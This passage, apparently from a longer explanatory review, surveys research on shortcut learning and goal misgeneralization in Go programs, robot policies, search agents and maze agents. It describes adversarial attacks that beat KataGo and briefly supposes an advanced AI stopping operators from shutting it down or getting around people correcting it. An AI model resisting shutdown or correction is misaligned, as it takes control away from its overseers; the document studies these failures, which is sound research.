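The board game Go is a stronger test of whether a correct world model prevents such failures. The best Go programs have the exact rules built in, use them to search possible future positions, and play far better than any human. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports a simple way to beat them.

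Players of Go take turns placing stones and capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Researchers trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker learned to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then captured the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo, but it otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

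KataGo's model of the rules can't prevent this because its search has to stop somewhere. A neural network then estimates who is winning. The network also suggests which moves to examine. Programmers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions examined. If a search considered just four moves at every turn, 65,536 visits would take it only eight moves ahead (4⁸ = 65,536). When the capture of a ring lies beyond the end of the search, the program depends on the network's learned heuristic for who is winning. More search helps, but the attack has worked even when KataGo used 10 million visits per move.

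Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix the weakness. KataGo's developers had already adopted the first, starting a small share of its practice games from hand-written positions with rings. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a program around a transformer, in case the usual convolutional networks were the cause. They then trained new attackers against each program.

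| Repair | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on hand-written ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits, so these are heavy losses. The first two repairs worked well against the attacks used in training, but not against variants with a larger ring or a different group inside it. People find these differences subtle and can defend against one version about as easily as another.

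The training did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new attacker won 81% of games when the program used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. Training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. Both sides then evaluate positions the same way, so neither has reason to try an attack that both rate as likely to fail. As in policy confounding, the agent's habits determine what it learns from. But lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation. In the nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against an attacker and still learned only about the kinds of rings it had encountered. It seems to have added special cases to its heuristic without learning the general principle.

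KataGo has a similar weakness that doesn't involve a ring. It gives away two stones and then can't take one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. An attack that exploits this weakness won 91% of games at 512 visits.

### Robots that follow the scene

Shortcuts also affect current robot policies, many of which are *vision-language-action models*, networks that receive camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. Developers mostly train these models to copy human demonstrations, not to earn reward. *Breaking Habits* (2025) notes that the agent helps create the false correlations in policy confounding but not in imitation learning, where they come from whoever recorded the demonstrations.

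Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several such policies on pairs of tasks, each with its own visual cue. In one simulation, a robot had to put a cube on a mat to its left or right. The background was always brown for the left mat and white for the right one during training. The instruction also named the task, but a policy could succeed without reading it. The researchers then swapped the cues, so that the instruction named one task and the visual cue matched the other.

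The table gives percentages of trials. The last column shows how often the robot attempted the task the scene suggested. SmolVLA-V1 is a version of SmolVLA built on an older vision-language model.

| Policy and cue | Success, usual cue | Success, swapped cue | Followed the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, camera angle | 70 | 0 | 99 |
| SmolVLA, camera angle | 62 | 10 | 0 |
| π₀, background | 94 | 0 | 100 |
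| SmolVLA, background | 98 | 5 | 0 |
| SmolVLA, real robot, cup colour and towel | 100 | 47.5 | 27.5 |
| SmolVLA-V1, real robot, cup colour and towel | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With the swapped cue, π₀ almost always carried out the wrong task. SmolVLA never did so in simulation, but it still failed at least nine times out of ten. Detecting and distinguishing these failures requires measuring both the success rate and how often each policy carries out the wrong task. The real-robot results are less certain because they come from a single training run for each condition, with 20 trials of each combination.

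The policies had trained on the same demonstrations, so the data alone don't determine whether a policy learns the shortcut. To study the difference, Gerigk and colleagues blocked information from the image or the instruction at each layer. In the early layers of all three networks they examined, the image pushed the planned action toward the wrong task. In SmolVLA, the instruction corrected this in later layers, but in the policies that took the shortcut, the instruction corrected it only weakly or also pushed the action toward the wrong task.

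They also trained policies with an extra objective that kept changing how the network represented the visual cue, so that the instruction became more reliable than the cue. With the swapped camera angle, π₀'s success rate rose from 0% to 48%, and it stopped doing the wrong task. The method was less reliable for a newer model, π₀.₅, which kept the shortcut in one of three training runs. Linear probes could still identify the task from the image features after training, so the networks still represented the cue but no longer relied on it.

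### One search for the whole question

Language-model agents show both good transfer and a new kind of shortcut. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four small language models to answer questions with a search tool. The tool searched computer-generated articles about 1,000 fictional people, which described their families, friends, jobs and hobbies. A typical question asks for the friend of a parent of Alice. The agent must find Alice's article to identify her parent, then the parent's article to identify the friend. It earns reward only for its final answer.

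The agents got much better at questions about the real world, even though they had trained only on invented people. On HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, one 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 40.1 to 60.9 out of 100. The score measures how much the agent's answer overlaps with the correct one. On newer questions about another fictional world, it rose from 9.9 to 34.2. The agents also did as well in a new world of the same size as in their training world, so they weren't relying on memorized facts about the people in the training world.

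Training on real questions also encouraged a shortcut, which was to rely on memorized facts. Before training, the same model scored 8 points higher on questions about real entities than on matching questions about fictional ones, because it already knew some of the facts. Training on real Wikipedia questions widened the gap to 11 points, and training in the fictional world closed it. Training on the real questions still produced better results on the older benchmarks, which are based on the same edition of Wikipedia, so memorized facts helped there.

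The shortcut in the fictional world appeared when Kabra and colleagues added more conditions to the questions, such as a person's hobby or date of birth. The extra conditions made searching easier, when they should have made the task harder. Suppose that in a world of 1,000 people, one in 50 has a given hobby and one in 50 has a given job. The hobby narrows the search to about 20 people, and adding the job usually leaves only the right one. An agent could therefore paste the whole question into the search tool and often get the article it needed without working out the steps.

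The agents kept doing this on real questions, which seldom contain such distinctive details. One question asked which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte". The agent searched for the entire question, then tried five paraphrases of it, and answered with a song by the performer, Julian Lennon. An agent trained without the extra conditions first found out who performed "Valotte", then searched for the song McCartney wrote for Lennon, and correctly answered "Hey Jude".

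Kabra and colleagues report that the agent began by pasting the whole question in the vast majority of cases about real people, and they blame this habit for its weaker transfer. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by preventing the agent from pasting the question. The successful agents didn't necessarily have a better world model. Breaking a question into parts is also a heuristic, but it depends on the question's structure, which is the same whether the people are real or invented.

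### Failures with and without a warning

Optical acceleration cancellation also fails in some conditions, such as when the ball is out of sight or spins very strongly. But we can predict these failures because we know the rule and the geometry behind it. The fielder also often gets a warning, because he can't cancel the optical acceleration of a ball that is out of reach.

A shortcut may fail without warning. After the agent in the maze slides on the ice, it is on a path it has taken many times, and nothing about its location indicates that the path now leads to the wrong goal. KataGo's network can rate a position as winning just before the opponent captures its ring of stones. Developers therefore have to look for these failures before they deploy an agent, and each kind needs a different test.

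To find habits like those in the maze, researchers can take control of the agent for a few steps partway through an episode, then let it continue from wherever it ends up. Repeating this test throughout training helps, because a score that rises and then falls suggests the agent once used information it has since learned to ignore. To find out whether the agent depends on a colour or an object, they can change one feature at a time, including changes that make the task easier.

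For robots, they can swap the cues and instructions. Gerigk and colleagues also devised a measure that doesn't require the robot to move. They record the network's internal representation of the planned action for each of the two training combinations, then present a swapped one and calculate:

action margin = (distance to the instructed task − distance to the task the scene suggests) / distance between the two tasks

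If the new representation is 3 units from the instructed task and 1 unit from the other task, and the two tasks are 4 units apart, the margin is (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. A positive margin means that the policy is relying more on the scene than on the instruction. Across 21 combinations of model and camera angle, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the robot took the shortcut. The search agents' shortcut is easier to spot because a developer can compare the agent's first search with the question.

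All these tests require someone to suspect the right cue or habit. Training an attacker doesn't, and researchers found the weakness in Go this way. But if an attacker fails to find a weakness, that doesn't prove there is none. During Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, three versions of the program held up fairly well against the attackers trained to beat them. The attacker from the last round beat every version, so the researchers concluded that those attackers had got stuck on poor strategies.

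## When does an agent keep its skill but pursue the wrong goal?

When Gerigk and colleagues swapped the visual cues, one robot policy carried out the wrong task almost every time, while another usually did neither task. Only the first showed goal misgeneralization, which means keeping a skill but pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of it in agents trained by reward. The designers rewarded only the behavior they intended, but during training an agent with a different goal would have earned just as much reward.

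### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of a randomly generated level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then moved it to random places that the agent could reach. The agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end. Langosco and colleagues use changes to the image's contrast as their example of agents losing skill instead.

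An agent that ignores the coin will often pick it up anyway, because the coin is in its path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava more successfully. It also kept moving right when it passed the coin.

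Langosco and colleagues also varied how many training levels had a randomly placed coin. With just 2% of such levels, agents were much more likely to go for the coin, and more of them helped further. This is a surprisingly small incentive. If an agent that only runs right misses the coin in 44.5% of those levels, as the 2023 baseline did, its average loss is:

0.02 × 0.445 × 10 ≈ 0.09 points per level

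That is less than 1% of the reward for a coin. The agents could evidently learn to approach the coin, but without those levels they had almost no incentive to. Even then, they missed it somewhat less often than a policy that could not see the coin, so they may have had a slight tendency to move toward it.

### Corners, gems and keys

In another experiment, the agent was a mouse in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random places inside a region around that corner. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

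An agent can learn to pursue a color as well as a place. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward doesn't determine which choice is correct, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

In the "keys and chests" experiment, agents pursued keys, which were only a means to the intended goal of opening chests. An agent earned reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agents still went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes an agent even spent the rest of the game trying to reach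 the pictures of keys in its inventory, which was displayed in the corner of the screen.

A low score in such a test could also mean that the agent had become incompetent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore checked that its agents still behaved capably and counted the keys they carried. No test maze had more than three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys had collected more than it could use.

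Treating a means as an end can also result from a faulty reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an agent that played *Montezuma's Revenge* for reward from a learned model instead of the game's score. The model gave reward for reaching the top of a ladder on the way to a key, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Unlike the key collectors, which gave up reward, this agent was collecting the reward it was trained on.

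### When does behaviour count as goal-directed?

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, τ. One treats it as the path of an "agent" that is trying to maximize some reward R. The other treats it as the path of a "device" d, a policy with no aim that just has some response for each state:

p_agent(τ) = sum over R of [weight of R × probability of τ given R]

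p_device(τ) = sum over d of [weight of d × probability of τ given d]

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new conditions and p_agent is greater than p_device on average over its paths.

Suppose a policy makes ten moves to the right across a grid. If it chooses at random among four moves on each square, the probability of this path is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. If it instead has a goal that is equally likely to be any of 100 squares, and makes each of the ten moves toward that goal with a probability of 0.9, the probability is 0.9¹⁰ / 100, or about 0.0035, assuming only one of those squares fits the path. The path is therefore over 3,000 times as likely under the goal-directed explanation.

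But the result depends heavily on the choice of weights. Suppose we give 1% of the weight on devices to rules that always move in the same direction, divided equally among the four directions. "Always move right" then has a weight of 0.0025 and produces this path with certainty, so the goal-directed explanation is now only about 1.4 times as likely. In a game like CoinRun, we can't use the definition to tell whether the agent has a goal until we decide how plausible a simple rule was to begin with.

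Langosco and colleagues tested their definition in a small grid, using paths they generated. A smaller −log p means that an explanation makes the path more likely.

| Behaviour | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that it is goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets lost from a new starting point | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
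| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The measure distinguishes an agent that gets lost from one that goes to the wrong place. The researchers acknowledge that calculating it is impractical in large environments, so it provides no evidence about the CoinRun agents.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition also never specifies what counts as low reward. This matters in the CoinRun replication, where 59% of the coins seems low only in comparison with what an agent gets by accident. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) instead requires the agent to be robustly capable at some other objective in the new conditions. It also proves that training that is ambiguous between two substantially different goals may produce an agent that optimizes the wrong one outside the training conditions, though the proof doesn't establish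 how often this happens.

### Bad guides and useless shields

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader definition that doesn't require a goal inside the agent. The system's behaviour must fit some unintended goal, and the system must still have the capabilities needed for the intended one.

In a well-known example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, it learned to follow an expert that visited them correctly. The researchers then replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this guide too, although it could observe that it was losing reward. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it no longer did anything coherent, so they classed that as a failure of capability.

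In another game, agents collected apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. A monster that attacked a shielded agent was destroyed along with the shield. Training episodes were short, so monsters were nearly always around and shields were valuable. In longer episodes, the agents destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when they should have switched to apples.

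A third agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. Chopping as fast as it could did no harm while the agent was clumsy, but destroyed the forest once it became skilful. Nobody had changed the environment, so the distribution shift came entirely from the agent's improvement.

Shah and colleagues also prompted a language model with examples of arithmetic problems that each had two unknown quantities. The model learned to output questions about the unknowns before giving an answer. Given a problem with no unknowns, it still output a needless question such as "What's 6?" This wasn't training by reward, since the examples were only in the prompt, but they had the same ambiguity because they fitted both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first".

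Other attempts gave less clear results. In the discussion of *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, one of the researchers recalls testing whether a model that summarized news would invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but the overall impression was that "it does weird stuff", not that it was competently pursuing a wrong goal. Published examples are the attempts that worked, so they don't show how common goal misgeneralization is compared with incoherent behavior.

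### Moving the cheese inside the network

If an agent has a goal, it might be possible to find the goal in its network and change it. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues tried this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), using one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In its training mazes, the cheese was always within a 5×5 region at the top right.

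The network didn't have one consistent wrong goal. Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the top right corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the corner, were enough to predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. Always predicting success would be 71.4% accurate, so using the distances eliminated over a third of the errors.

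The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. This is hard to reconcile with efficient planning, because cheese just behind a wall may be 20 steps away, and a planner that minimizes steps should treat it as distant. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby triggers the mouse to pursue it.

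About halfway through the network, they found that 11 of the 128 channels had activations that tracked the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels affected the mouse's moves, they replaced the activations with ones from another maze. When the cheese was in a different position in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move at the dividing point changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same position, the move changed in only 11%.

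They could also redirect the mouse by setting one of 32,768 activations to a large positive value. The mouse then often ignored the real cheese and headed for the corresponding part of the maze. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that lead directly to the target. For example, three moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 give (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4)^(1/3) ≈ 0.66. In 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. The edits worked less well the farther the target was from the route to the top right corner.

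The channels help guide the mouse, and editing them can redirect it, but they may not represent a goal. They encode where the cheese is, which makes them a state representation that the policy uses. An edit could work by making the network respond as if the cheese were elsewhere, without changing what the mouse pursues. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the activations caused by the cheese was often equivalent to preventing the network from perceiving it. Probing doesn't resolve this either. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024), linear probes on a different maze network detected cheese at a chosen position almost perfectly, but they did so from the first layer, where the network has barely processed the image.

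The evidence about the unintended goal is weaker. Mini and colleagues computed how the activations changed when they altered a maze so that its top right point was higher up. Adding this change to the activations in other mazes made the mouse more likely to head for the corner. Subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to go there, though we might expect it to if the change encoded how strongly the corner attracts the mouse.

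Agents with several targets may not represent each one separately. In a later experiment, a smaller network learned a maze game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, to unlock the way to a gem. Even with every lock removed and a clear path to the gem, the agent went for the blue key first about 93% of the time. The same channels responded to all the targets, but at different levels. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go for the green key first 94% of the time, but no constant added to that layer made it go for the red key first more than 52% of the time.

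In normal play, these activations rise as the agent collects the keys. Adding a constant to them may therefore make the network respond as if the agent had already collected the blue key. If so, the edit moves the agent to a later stage of a routine rather than giving it a new goal.

### Preferences left over from earlier training

The experiments of 2021 and 2022 showed that an agent could pursue the wrong goal, but they usually tested a single alternative that the researchers had planned. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether an agent's training history can predict which goal it will pursue. They trained agents in a maze to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them on a second object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, for 100 episodes per pair.

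Nothing in the training determined how an agent should choose between two objects, but the choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the choice as:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the object chosen more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

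Values from the first stage of training persisted after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each colour and shape has its own value, and training raises the values of the goal's features until their total reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. The agent then trains on a red diamond, which is already worth 2 because it is red. Training splits the missing 2 points equally, raising red to 3 and diamond to 1. The red diamond is now worth 4, but the red cross is worth 3 + 2 = 5, so the agent should prefer its old goal to the new one.

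The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. It predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried. A version fitted only to agents trained in one stage also predicted the choices of agents trained in two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

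Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour, which Brown and Young attribute to a known bias of convolutional networks. But the agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line, also a convolutional network trained with PPO, preferred colour. The preferred feature apparently depends on the particular colours and shapes. Brown and Young trained each agent only once and used one type of network, so their method for predicting preferences may generalize better than the preferences themselves.

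### A language model and a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward the key.

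In a third set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key (71.4% versus 75.5%), but with about 100 runs of each, that difference could easily be chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress from text about games. This resembles the keys-and-chests result, except that the key diverts the model without replacing its goal. The model can head for a useless key from the beginning of a run, so this isn't *goal drift*, which Arike, Donoway and colleagues define in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* as a tendency to deviate from the original objective over time.

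An agent can also fail while pursuing the right goal if its internal map of the environment is wrong. Arghal and colleagues trained a nonlinear probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The reconstruction was about 70% accurate and tended to blur the positions of the agent and the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been optimal on the reconstructed one. With only four possible moves, some of this agreement must be coincidence. But the result shows that researchers can't infer a wrong goal just from competent-looking movement in the wrong direction.

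The researchers couldn't confirm that the model uses this map. Replacing activations in one layer, at the positions where the probe had found the map, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers.

### Is "go right" a goal?

One reason to say the CoinRun agents have a goal is that they behave flexibly. They reach the end of levels they have never seen, with enemies and pits in new arrangements, so they haven't memorized a sequence of moves. We can predict what they will do better by assuming they are trying to get to the right than by using any list of button presses.

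But "press right, and jump if something is in the way" predicts nearly the same behaviour, and this control heuristic doesn't represent the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent's goal was to reach the wall at the end by letting it pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept running through it every time. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimated future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall, with or without a coin there. The agent therefore wasn't trying to reach the wall or the states its critic rated highest. It may have been trying to get as far right as possible, or it may just have been moving right.

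*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that such questions have no objective answer, because a measure of goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. "Move right", "get as far right as possible" and "reach the end" fit the ordinary levels equally well. The objection is strong as long as researchers only watch the agent in levels like these. It is weaker where the descriptions predict different behaviour. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) suggests what to look for, which is whether a goal combines flexibly with new knowledge about the world to guide behaviour. For CoinRun, that suggests tests like these:

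| Change | Agent with the goal of reaching the end | Agent that moves right and jumps |
|---|---|---|
| The only route first leads far to the left | takes the detour | gets stuck |
| The agent starts beyond the end | turns back | keeps going right |
| A switch that the agent has learned to use opens a shortcut | uses the switch | runs past it |
| Researchers edit where the network represents the end | heads for the new place | has no such representation to edit |

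As with the paddle, an extra rule could explain success on any single test, but it would less easily explain success on several unrelated tests without further training.

The maze agents already pass a version of the detour test, because their mazes have no loops and the only direct route to the corner often leads away from it before turning back. An agent that only moved up and right would get stuck in dead ends, so going to the corner is a better candidate for a goal than going right in CoinRun. But the influence of straight-line distance and the partial success of the edits suggest several competing attractions more than one goal with a plan to reach it. Brown and Young's consistent scores fit either explanation, since an agent that turned toward whichever object activated its network most would also have consistent preferences.

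*Misgeneralization as a misnomer* argues that an AI that cares about one wrong concept poses a different problem from an AI with many drives that happened to combine to steer it toward the intended target during training. The maze network looks more like the second case. Looking for a single wrong goal would miss what controls the network, and correcting one of its attractions might leave the others unchanged.

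### How far a wrong goal can reach

Langosco and colleagues argue that wrong goals may be more dangerous than lost skills, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a capable one with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Their example is an advanced AI system that stops its operators from shutting it down. How far this applies depends on what produces the agent's behaviour. An agent that only moves right will stop if its path is blocked, while one that aims for the end of the level and can plan with a world model will look for another way.

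The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment to explain how a general-purpose AI model could acquire the wrong goal. The experiment illustrates well how training can leave a goal ambiguous, but it is much weaker evidence about how a system that plans would pursue a wrong goal, because the CoinRun agent may not plan.

Simple habits can still do harm. The tree-chopping agent destroyed its forest without needing a plan, because it was skilled enough to chop trees faster than they grew back. With a world model, an agent can also get around obstacles, which matters most when the obstacle is a person trying to correct the agent.

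## Which training conditions favour prediction over shortcuts?

An agent has no incentive to give up a shortcut that always earns reward in training. Developers can vary the training conditions so that the shortcut fails, or change the agent's inputs, network or objectives so that a better rule is easier to learn. But an agent trained without the shortcut doesn't necessarily learn to predict. When researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects given to agents in *Pong*, the retrained agents could play well just by reacting to the ball.

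### More levels

An agent can do well on a small set of levels by memorizing what to do in each one. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) tested how many levels it takes to prevent this. They created Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. For each game, they trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did far better on their training levels than on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

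A memorized move helps less often as the number of levels grows. If it works at one spot in one of 100 levels, it helps in 1% of episodes. With 10,000 levels it helps in 0.01%, while jumping over pits helps in every level that has a pit. In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels even raised scores on the training levels. This suggests the agents were learning things that carried over from one level to another.

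In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues had agents play the levels in the same order every time and start again from the first level whenever they failed. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but rarely got beyond the 20th. When the researchers randomized the order, the agents scored poorly because they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Agents train on Atari games in roughly the same way, so they can get high scores without learning much about those games in general.

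Varied training removes a shortcut only if it varies the feature the shortcut relies on. In CoinRun, a Procgen game, agents trained on random levels didn't learn to seek the coin when it was always at the right end. A good score on new levels also doesn't show that an agent predicts, since a reactive rule can work on them too.

### Levels that expose the agent's mistakes

Even if training includes levels where a shortcut fails, they may be too rare to change what the policy learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes training on the levels where the agent's regret, the gap between its return and the best possible return, is highest.

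Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching cheese, which is in the corner of the maze in 99% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99 points, so it has little to gain by learning to look for the cheese. But its regret is 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it isn't. A program that picks the levels with the highest regret will therefore keep picking levels with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to follow it.

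Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across levels. Researchers have proved that if an agent that can see the whole level comes within ε of this minimum, it is also within ε of the best possible average return on any mixture of the levels. Ordinary training offers no such guarantee, because a policy that pursues a wrong goal can be within ε of the best return in training if the levels that expose that goal make up no more than ε of the training set.

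They tested this in three small maze games, varying the share of revealing levels from one in 100,000 to one in 10. With random sampling, agents pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third. Methods based on regret worked with rarer revealing levels. The most successful one stored levels with high regret, trained agents on them and made small random changes to create similar ones. When given the best possible score for each level, it produced agents that pursued the right goal in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing.

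In practice, developers seldom know the best possible score. They can estimate it from the highest score the agent has ever achieved on the level, but this can hide the agent's mistakes. If a maze has three chests but the agent has never opened more than one, its estimated regret is zero when it opens one again, although its true regret is two chests. In the keys-and-chests game, the editing method did worse than random sampling when it relied on these estimates.

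Another problem is that some regret can't be eliminated, as Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Suppose cheese is behind one of two identical doors and the mouse has time to open only one. The mouse can succeed at most half the time, so its regret stays at 0.5. A program that selects mazes only by highest regret will keep choosing this one and ignore another where the mouse could reduce its regret from 0.3 to 0. Beukman and colleagues developed an algorithm that continues to learn from the other mazes.

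Regret-based training also needs a reward that is correct in the rare levels and a way to generate those levels. It favours the intended goal over a wrong one, but it favours prediction only if the levels contain problems that a reactive rule can't solve. A mouse heading for cheese it can see, for example, may not need to predict anything.

### Varied physics

Changing the physics between episodes gives an agent a more direct reason to learn how its environment works. If an object's weight varies and the agent can't observe its weight directly, no fixed push will suit every episode. But the weight stays the same within an episode, unlike random noise in each reading, so the agent can infer it from how far the object moves.

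To do this, the agent needs memory. The policy in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) uses the current state, the goal, and a recurrent network's summary of past states and actions. Training by reward can shape this summary to include whatever helps the agent choose its next action, so nobody has to specify which physical quantities it should contain.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports the best-known test of this idea. OpenAI researchers trained a recurrent policy in simulation and gradually widened the range of conditions as it improved. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. They also tested policies on a real robot hand in an easier task, turning a block to match a series of target orientations. A policy trained with widening ranges averaged 13.3 successes in a row, while one trained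 for the same time with fixed, hand-chosen ranges averaged 2.7.

The policy also adapted during an episode. In simulated trials of 50 cube flips, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average and later flips took about 4. When the researchers erased the network's memory after the 10th and 30th flips, the policy slowed down and then recovered, although the physics had not changed. Changing the physics while leaving the memory intact also slowed the policy down, and made it more likely to fail than a memory reset did. This is good evidence that the policy was using what it had learned about the current conditions.

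The researchers then trained small nonlinear probes to determine from the network's memory whether a physical quantity was above or below its average. At the start of an episode, the probes did little better than guessing. Within seconds, their accuracy rose above 80% for the cube's size but only to 50–60% for its mass, which probably matters less for turning the faces. In the block task, probes for size were 68% accurate on a policy trained with a narrow range of conditions and 83% on one trained with a wide range.

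That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the policies trained on wider ranges had also trained for longer. *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) provides a better comparison, between recurrent walking policies trained with and without varied physics. A decoder estimated most physical quantities about equally well from both. The researchers suggest that any summary of recent movements contains enough information for a rough guess. The exception was the forward-backward position of the robot's pelvic centre of mass, for which the error was 30.8% with varied physics and 62.4% without.

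So a successful probe doesn't show that varied physics caused the network to infer these quantities. The memory resets are stronger evidence that the network used the information in its memory. Even then, a policy could use a cube's size to adjust a reactive rule for gripping without predicting where the cube will go, much as a driver might brake earlier on ice without working out the stopping distance.

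An agent can also respond to variety by becoming cautious. According to *Context is Everything* (2022), randomizing the physics often leads to conservative policies that don't adapt to new environments. A walking robot might take short, slow steps on every surface instead of working out how slippery each one is. The robot may also later encounter a load or a change in friction outside the training range, and Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Domain Randomization* that performance then drops. They instead adapt a learned dynamics model to the conditions where the robot will work and train the policy with it. Their two-legged robots coped with loads of up to 80% of their own weight and with an oiled floor.

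### Separating memory from choice

The structure of a network can also make some solutions easier to learn. Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024), in *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, trained agents on a task that monkeys had already learned. A target appears on the ground 1 to 4 m away and vanishes after 0.3 seconds. The agent must steer to the remembered location with a simulated joystick and stop within 65 cm of it. There are no landmarks, so the agent must track its position from its joystick commands and noisy observations of its own speed.

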